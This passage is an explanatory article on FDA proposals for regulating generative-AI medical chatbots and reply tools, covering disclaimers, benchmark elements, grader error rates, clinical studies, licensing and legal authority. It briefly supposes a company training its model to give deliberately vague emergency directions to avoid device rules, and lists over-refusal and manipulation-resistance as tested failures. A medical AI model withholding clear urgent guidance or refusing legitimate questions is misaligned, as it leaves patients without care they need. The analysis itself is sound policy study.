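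According to Innolitics, functions that patients use may move up the second scale because patients cannot check the output. The chatbot's answer may therefore rank above the nurse's draft even if the words are identical. The chatbot's place on the scale can also change during a conversation. A patient might begin by asking which painkillers affect clotting and end by asking whether she can wait until Monday. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA is considering how to assess such products over realistic conversations, since a conversation that starts with information can end with the product directing action.

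### Why "talk to your doctor" changes little

Many chatbots end a medical answer by telling the user to consult a doctor. The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so this line would not make advice that directs action any less directive.

Suppose the chatbot tells the patient on warfarin that her dark stools probably come from her iron tablets, and that she should talk to her doctor if she is worried. The advice applies only if she is worried, and the explanation gives her a reason not to be. Careful wording has the same problem. "People with readings like yours often take two units less" contains no instruction, but it will lead many patients to do the same.

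The line can also be bad advice. A patient with a bleeding stomach should not wait a week for her doctor's next appointment.

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA is still considering how the line affects merely informational answers. There is less dispute about answers that direct action. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include the companies that want disclaimers to count, calls the FDA's view correct.

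A disclaimer such as "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is evidence about intended use, so it can help keep a product from being a device. It would not lower the risk ranking of a product that is already a device.

### An exam for the finished product

The FDA reasons that software with open-ended inputs needs a competency-based approach, similar to the way medical schools and boards assess doctors. They test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skill, watch the doctor work under supervision, and then infer that the doctor can handle cases they didn't test. The first stage of the FDA's approach is benchmarking, which uses large numbers of test cases without real patients.

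The FDA would test the product as it will be set up in practice, not the foundation model alone. A high score for GPT-5.1 on a medical exam would therefore give the FDA little information about a reply tool that gives the model one clinic note and a page of instructions.

Innolitics lists ten elements, from which the maker and the FDA would choose according to the product's use and risk:

| Element | What the tests would look for |
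|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Prompt escalation as a case develops, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift, without refusing too much |
| Calibration | No false confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early |
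| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, units, implausible readings |
| Communication | Plain language and empathy, no coercion, and attention to automation bias |
| Reliability | Similar answers across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Patient groups | Similar performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Acting as an agent | Noticing when a tool fails, and asking a human before anything irreversible |

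The first element would catch a draft that answers the question about the knee but ignores the stools. The eighth covers models that change their answers when a question is reworded, as Bolla and colleagues found with exam questions.

The first two elements also conflict with the decision support rules. Weissman and colleagues treated a model as breaking the FDA's limits when it gave specific directions in an emergency. Under the competency approach, a model that held back those directions could fail for escalating too slowly or refusing too much. A company might therefore train its model to be vague to keep the product outside the device rules. A competitor that accepted device status would have to train the same model to be direct, which would be better for the patient on warfarin.

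Automation bias is an awkward fit for this list because a benchmark can test only whether the software's wording encourages too much trust. Testing whether clinicians actually trust it too much requires an experiment with them.

#### Who marks the exam

The maker would have to set its methods and pass marks before the test. The graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA would accept another language model as a grader if it were also independent of both.

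Innolitics, which builds such systems for clients and would benefit from the approach, suggests having experts grade 1,000 of 10,000 reports, then training a model on those grades to assess the rest. At five minutes a report, this could cut the doctor's time from about 833 hours to 83.

But even a good grader can badly overestimate the rate of harmful answers when they are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the grader classifies 95% of harmful answers and 95% of safe ones correctly. It would flag 95 harmful answers and 495 safe ones, so 5.9% of answers would appear harmful when the true figure is 1%. The grader would work much better as a filter. Doctors could review the 590 flagged answers in about 49 hours, at about five minutes each, and would miss only five harmful ones, assuming the grader isn't prone to the same mistakes as the product.

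The FDA names three problems with public benchmarks: the model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, and the questions may not resemble real use. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. But the exam would need a steady supply of new, secret questions, or models would soon have seen them in training.

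### From old records to live patients

Benchmarks may not show how a product performs in a clinic, so the FDA adds a second stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients. A reply tool might go through them like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the tool on real messages from past years, ideally ones where the records show which patients turned out to be bleeding.
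2. In a shadow deployment, the tool drafts replies to today's messages, but nobody treating the patients sees them.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors present a case to the product, and one of them might mention the dark stools last.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the tool's work on real cases, with or without knowing what produced it.
5. In a prospective study, clinicians use the tool on real patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

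The FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study. This is sensible for a tool that sorts messages, but less so for one whose safety depends on a reviewing nurse. A shadow deployment is safe because the nurse never sees the draft, but for the same reason it can't be used to test whether she would have caught an error. Simulations can partly fill this gap. For example, the experiment with Spanish family doctors put no patients at risk and measured how often the doctors followed a wrong suggestion.

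A prospective study of rare emergencies would have to be very large. Suppose nurses working alone miss 5% of emergencies, and a maker wants to show that nurses with the tool miss no more than 7%. If both groups actually miss the same share, the study needs about 1,900 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. At one emergency per 100 messages, that is about 190,000 messages per group. Clinics as busy as Stanford's in 2023 would take nearly three years to receive all these messages.

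The FDA acknowledges that these studies may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks how makers should set the sample size. Old messages would often be a better source of data, because makers can search years of records for emergencies instead of waiting for new ones.

### Which doctor should the software match?

A draft reply has no single right answer, so the FDA needs another standard to judge it by. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible standards from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, and "a median clinician in practice".

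These standards are very different. Suppose five doctors miss 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 of every 100 emergencies. Software that matched the median doctor would miss five. It would do worse than two of the doctors but better than the average of eight, because the doctor who misses 20 raises the average.

If three doctors who each miss 5% of cases voted on every case and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Real doctors tend to miss the same difficult cases, so a real panel would do worse, but it would still be a much harder standard to meet than the median doctor.

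The median is a suitable standard for a product used by people who would otherwise see an ordinary doctor. It is too low for a product that replaces a specialist, and may be too high for a patient facing a six-month wait. The case for a panel is that one product may serve hundreds of hospitals, so software that tends to overlook dark stools would harm patients at all of them, while a doctor who does the same harms only their own.

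### Licensing software like a doctor

According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026), as well as proposals by Patel and Blumenthal (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) and Freyer and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), and adapts the idea to device law.

In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues argued for licensing AI tools. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes their plan as a pathway similar to a physician's, with rigorous training before release. Doctors complete medical school, internship, residency and written exams, and then need continuing education.

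The argument for licensing language models is that device law works best for products that do one thing, because the maker can state that use and test it. A language model can attempt almost any medical task, and society already licenses people who can do that. A licence also has to be renewed, which suits software that changes several times a year better than a single clearance does.

The analogy is weakest on what an exam proves. When a doctor passes, the examiners can assume much that they didn't test, such as that the doctor would give the same answer to a reworded question. The rewording study by Bolla and colleagues suggests that this is not safe to assume of a language model. However, a maker can test software on thousands of cases, more than any doctor could sit through, and the result applies to every copy of that version.

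Disciplining a model would also be difficult. Doctors know they can lose their licence, income and reputation if they harm patients. Withdrawing a model's licence would stop every copy at once, but the threat of losing it would not deter the model, so the deterrent would have to apply to the company or the hospital.

The FDA's version is more limited than a medical licence. A licensed doctor may treat any condition they are competent to treat, while the FDA would still authorise a finished product for stated uses, so passing the exam would not allow ChatGPT to practise medicine.

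Some doctors oppose licensing AI at all. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the American Medical Association in March, called for the association to draft model state laws that would prevent AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also called for a ban on independent licences for AI "providers". Doctors have an obvious interest in keeping out a competitor, but it is still fair to ask who would be responsible for a licensed model's mistakes.

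### What the comments asked for

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies all commented. According to RAPS, there were more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking devices on the two scales but thinks a maker and a reviewer could easily place the same product differently. It wants objective criteria with worked examples from several fields of medicine. It also fears that with sharp cutoffs, a small difference in how someone describes a device would bring a much heavier burden, and makers would design around the cutoffs instead of reducing the risk.

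That fear is realistic, because the decision support rules already give makers a reason to keep bedside monitor readings out of summaries and emergency filters out of reply tools. But the two requests are in tension, since objective criteria tend to create lines. Worked examples would help more than definitions, as they do in the FDA's guidance on decision support.

The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts software that collects information for discussion at a future visit with software that recommends changing a medicine now. The distinction is reasonable, but the first kind is not always safe, because waiting for a future visit is dangerous for the patient on warfarin. The Chamber partly allows for this by asking the FDA to count the harm from sending too few people to care as well as the harm from sending too many.

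The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it implies a human-like, general ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information, identifying treatment options and recognising when a case needs escalation. Most of these tasks are already among the FDA's ten elements, so the dispute is largely about what a pass would mean. The Chamber is right to want a narrow meaning, because a product that passed on portal messages could still be poor at discharge advice, and buyers might not notice the difference if both uses carried the label "competent".

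Vaidya reports that provider groups concentrated on accountability. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. Few commenters would disagree, so the argument is about who decides which products are risky.

Device makers set out their position before the discussion paper appeared. RAPS reports that after the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the trade group AdvaMed told the agency that its existing powers were enough for generative products, while the American College of Radiology said that the FDA needed to update its review pathways. In a later round of comments on monitoring, AdvaMed warned that duplicate requirements could harm patient safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. In November 2025, CTA proposed applying the existing frameworks first, adapting them for all kinds of AI if they fall short, and writing rules for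 generative AI only if that also fails.

Starting with existing rules is sound for a product like UpDoc, where a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. It is less convincing for free text, because the FDA expects its current numerical measures to be incomplete for that kind of output.

### The line the FDA left alone

Covington points out that the FDA does not say in the paper which generative functions are devices, a gap that matters more to most hospitals than anything in the ten elements. The FDA acknowledges that companies use generative software in many ways in health care, and that some or all of these uses may fall outside the focus of its oversight. It also does not explain how the risk ranking relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each level would require.

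The line between decision support and devices therefore stays where the January 2026 guidance put it. Suppose two companies sell reply tools built on the same model. One tool lists options for the nurse and links its sources, and its maker concludes that it is Non-Device CDS. The other recommends a single course of action in urgent cases, and its maker accepts that it is a device. Under the FDA's ideas, the second company would have to test whether its tool misses emergencies, responds differently when a message is reworded, or performs differently across patient groups. The first company would not have to test anything, although a nurse could miss the same bleed with either tool.

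The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device, applying the exclusions in section 520(o), before ranking its risk. This is the correct legal order. It also means that stricter device rules give companies more reason to design functions that qualify for an exclusion.

### Does the FDA have the power?

The FDA declined to address in the paper whether its ideas fit its existing legal powers. The answer differs from one idea to another.

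Testing before sale has the strongest legal basis. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it can set special controls, which are requirements that later products of the same type must also meet. Congress lists performance standards and surveillance after sale among these controls. The FDA could therefore write the relevant elements into the first De Novo decision for a generative product. Congress has also told the agency to ask only for the information it needs and to take the least burdensome route. A demand for all ten elements from a narrow product could therefore be challenged, but the FDA proposes to choose among them.

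The Chamber argues, correctly, that the two scales cannot decide a device's class, predicate or route to market, because the statute already governs those. The class depends on which controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The harm from a wrong output and the strength of human oversight are both relevant to that judgement, so the FDA may consider them as long as it does not let a device's position on the scales determine its class.

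Permanent monitoring is harder because section 522 of the Act usually limits the surveillance the FDA can order to 36 months. The section covers certain Class II and III devices, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Emory's reply tool went through five models in less than 36 months, so an order could expire while the software was still changing. This weakens the case for accepting less evidence before sale in return for monitoring.

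The FDA cannot license software as a practitioner, because states license clinicians. A state that tried to license a medical device could conflict with section 521 of the Act, which bars states from adding safety or effectiveness requirements to the federal ones for devices. As with the lawsuits barred by *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the conflict would be greatest for devices with premarket approval.

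The risk ranking would not let the FDA regulate software that Congress excluded. A reply tool could rank near the top for both directiveness and harm and still be exempt if it met the four criteria. The FDA could try to narrow the exemption by reading the criteria more strictly, but courts now give its reading less weight. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so judges would decide for themselves whether "recommendations" includes a single recommendation.

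### What Congress could change

In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) asked Congress for limits on chatbots. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the AMA wants chatbots to identify themselves as AI, disclose whether a clinician oversees them, and never pose as licensed clinicians. The AMA also wants limits on chatbots diagnosing and treating mental illness, and FDA review when a chatbot's output serves as clinical care rather than general information.

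The last request would change the law less than it seems to. Software that gives recommendations to patients is already outside the decision support exemption, and the FDA could already review much of it under its definition of intended use. A statute would mainly remove the agency's discretion to leave that software unreviewed.

The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the software. This is closer to a licence than anything in the FDA's paper, though prescribing would still depend on device review.

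Neither proposal would cover drafted replies or record summaries, whose regulatory status depends on section 520(o). Congress could add severity of harm to the four criteria, so that a tool handling possible emergencies would lose the exemption even if its output went through a nurse first. This would be difficult to draft, because software that warns a doctor about combining warfarin and ibuprofen can also lead to a fatal bleed if it fails, and hospitals have used simple versions of it for years without FDA review.
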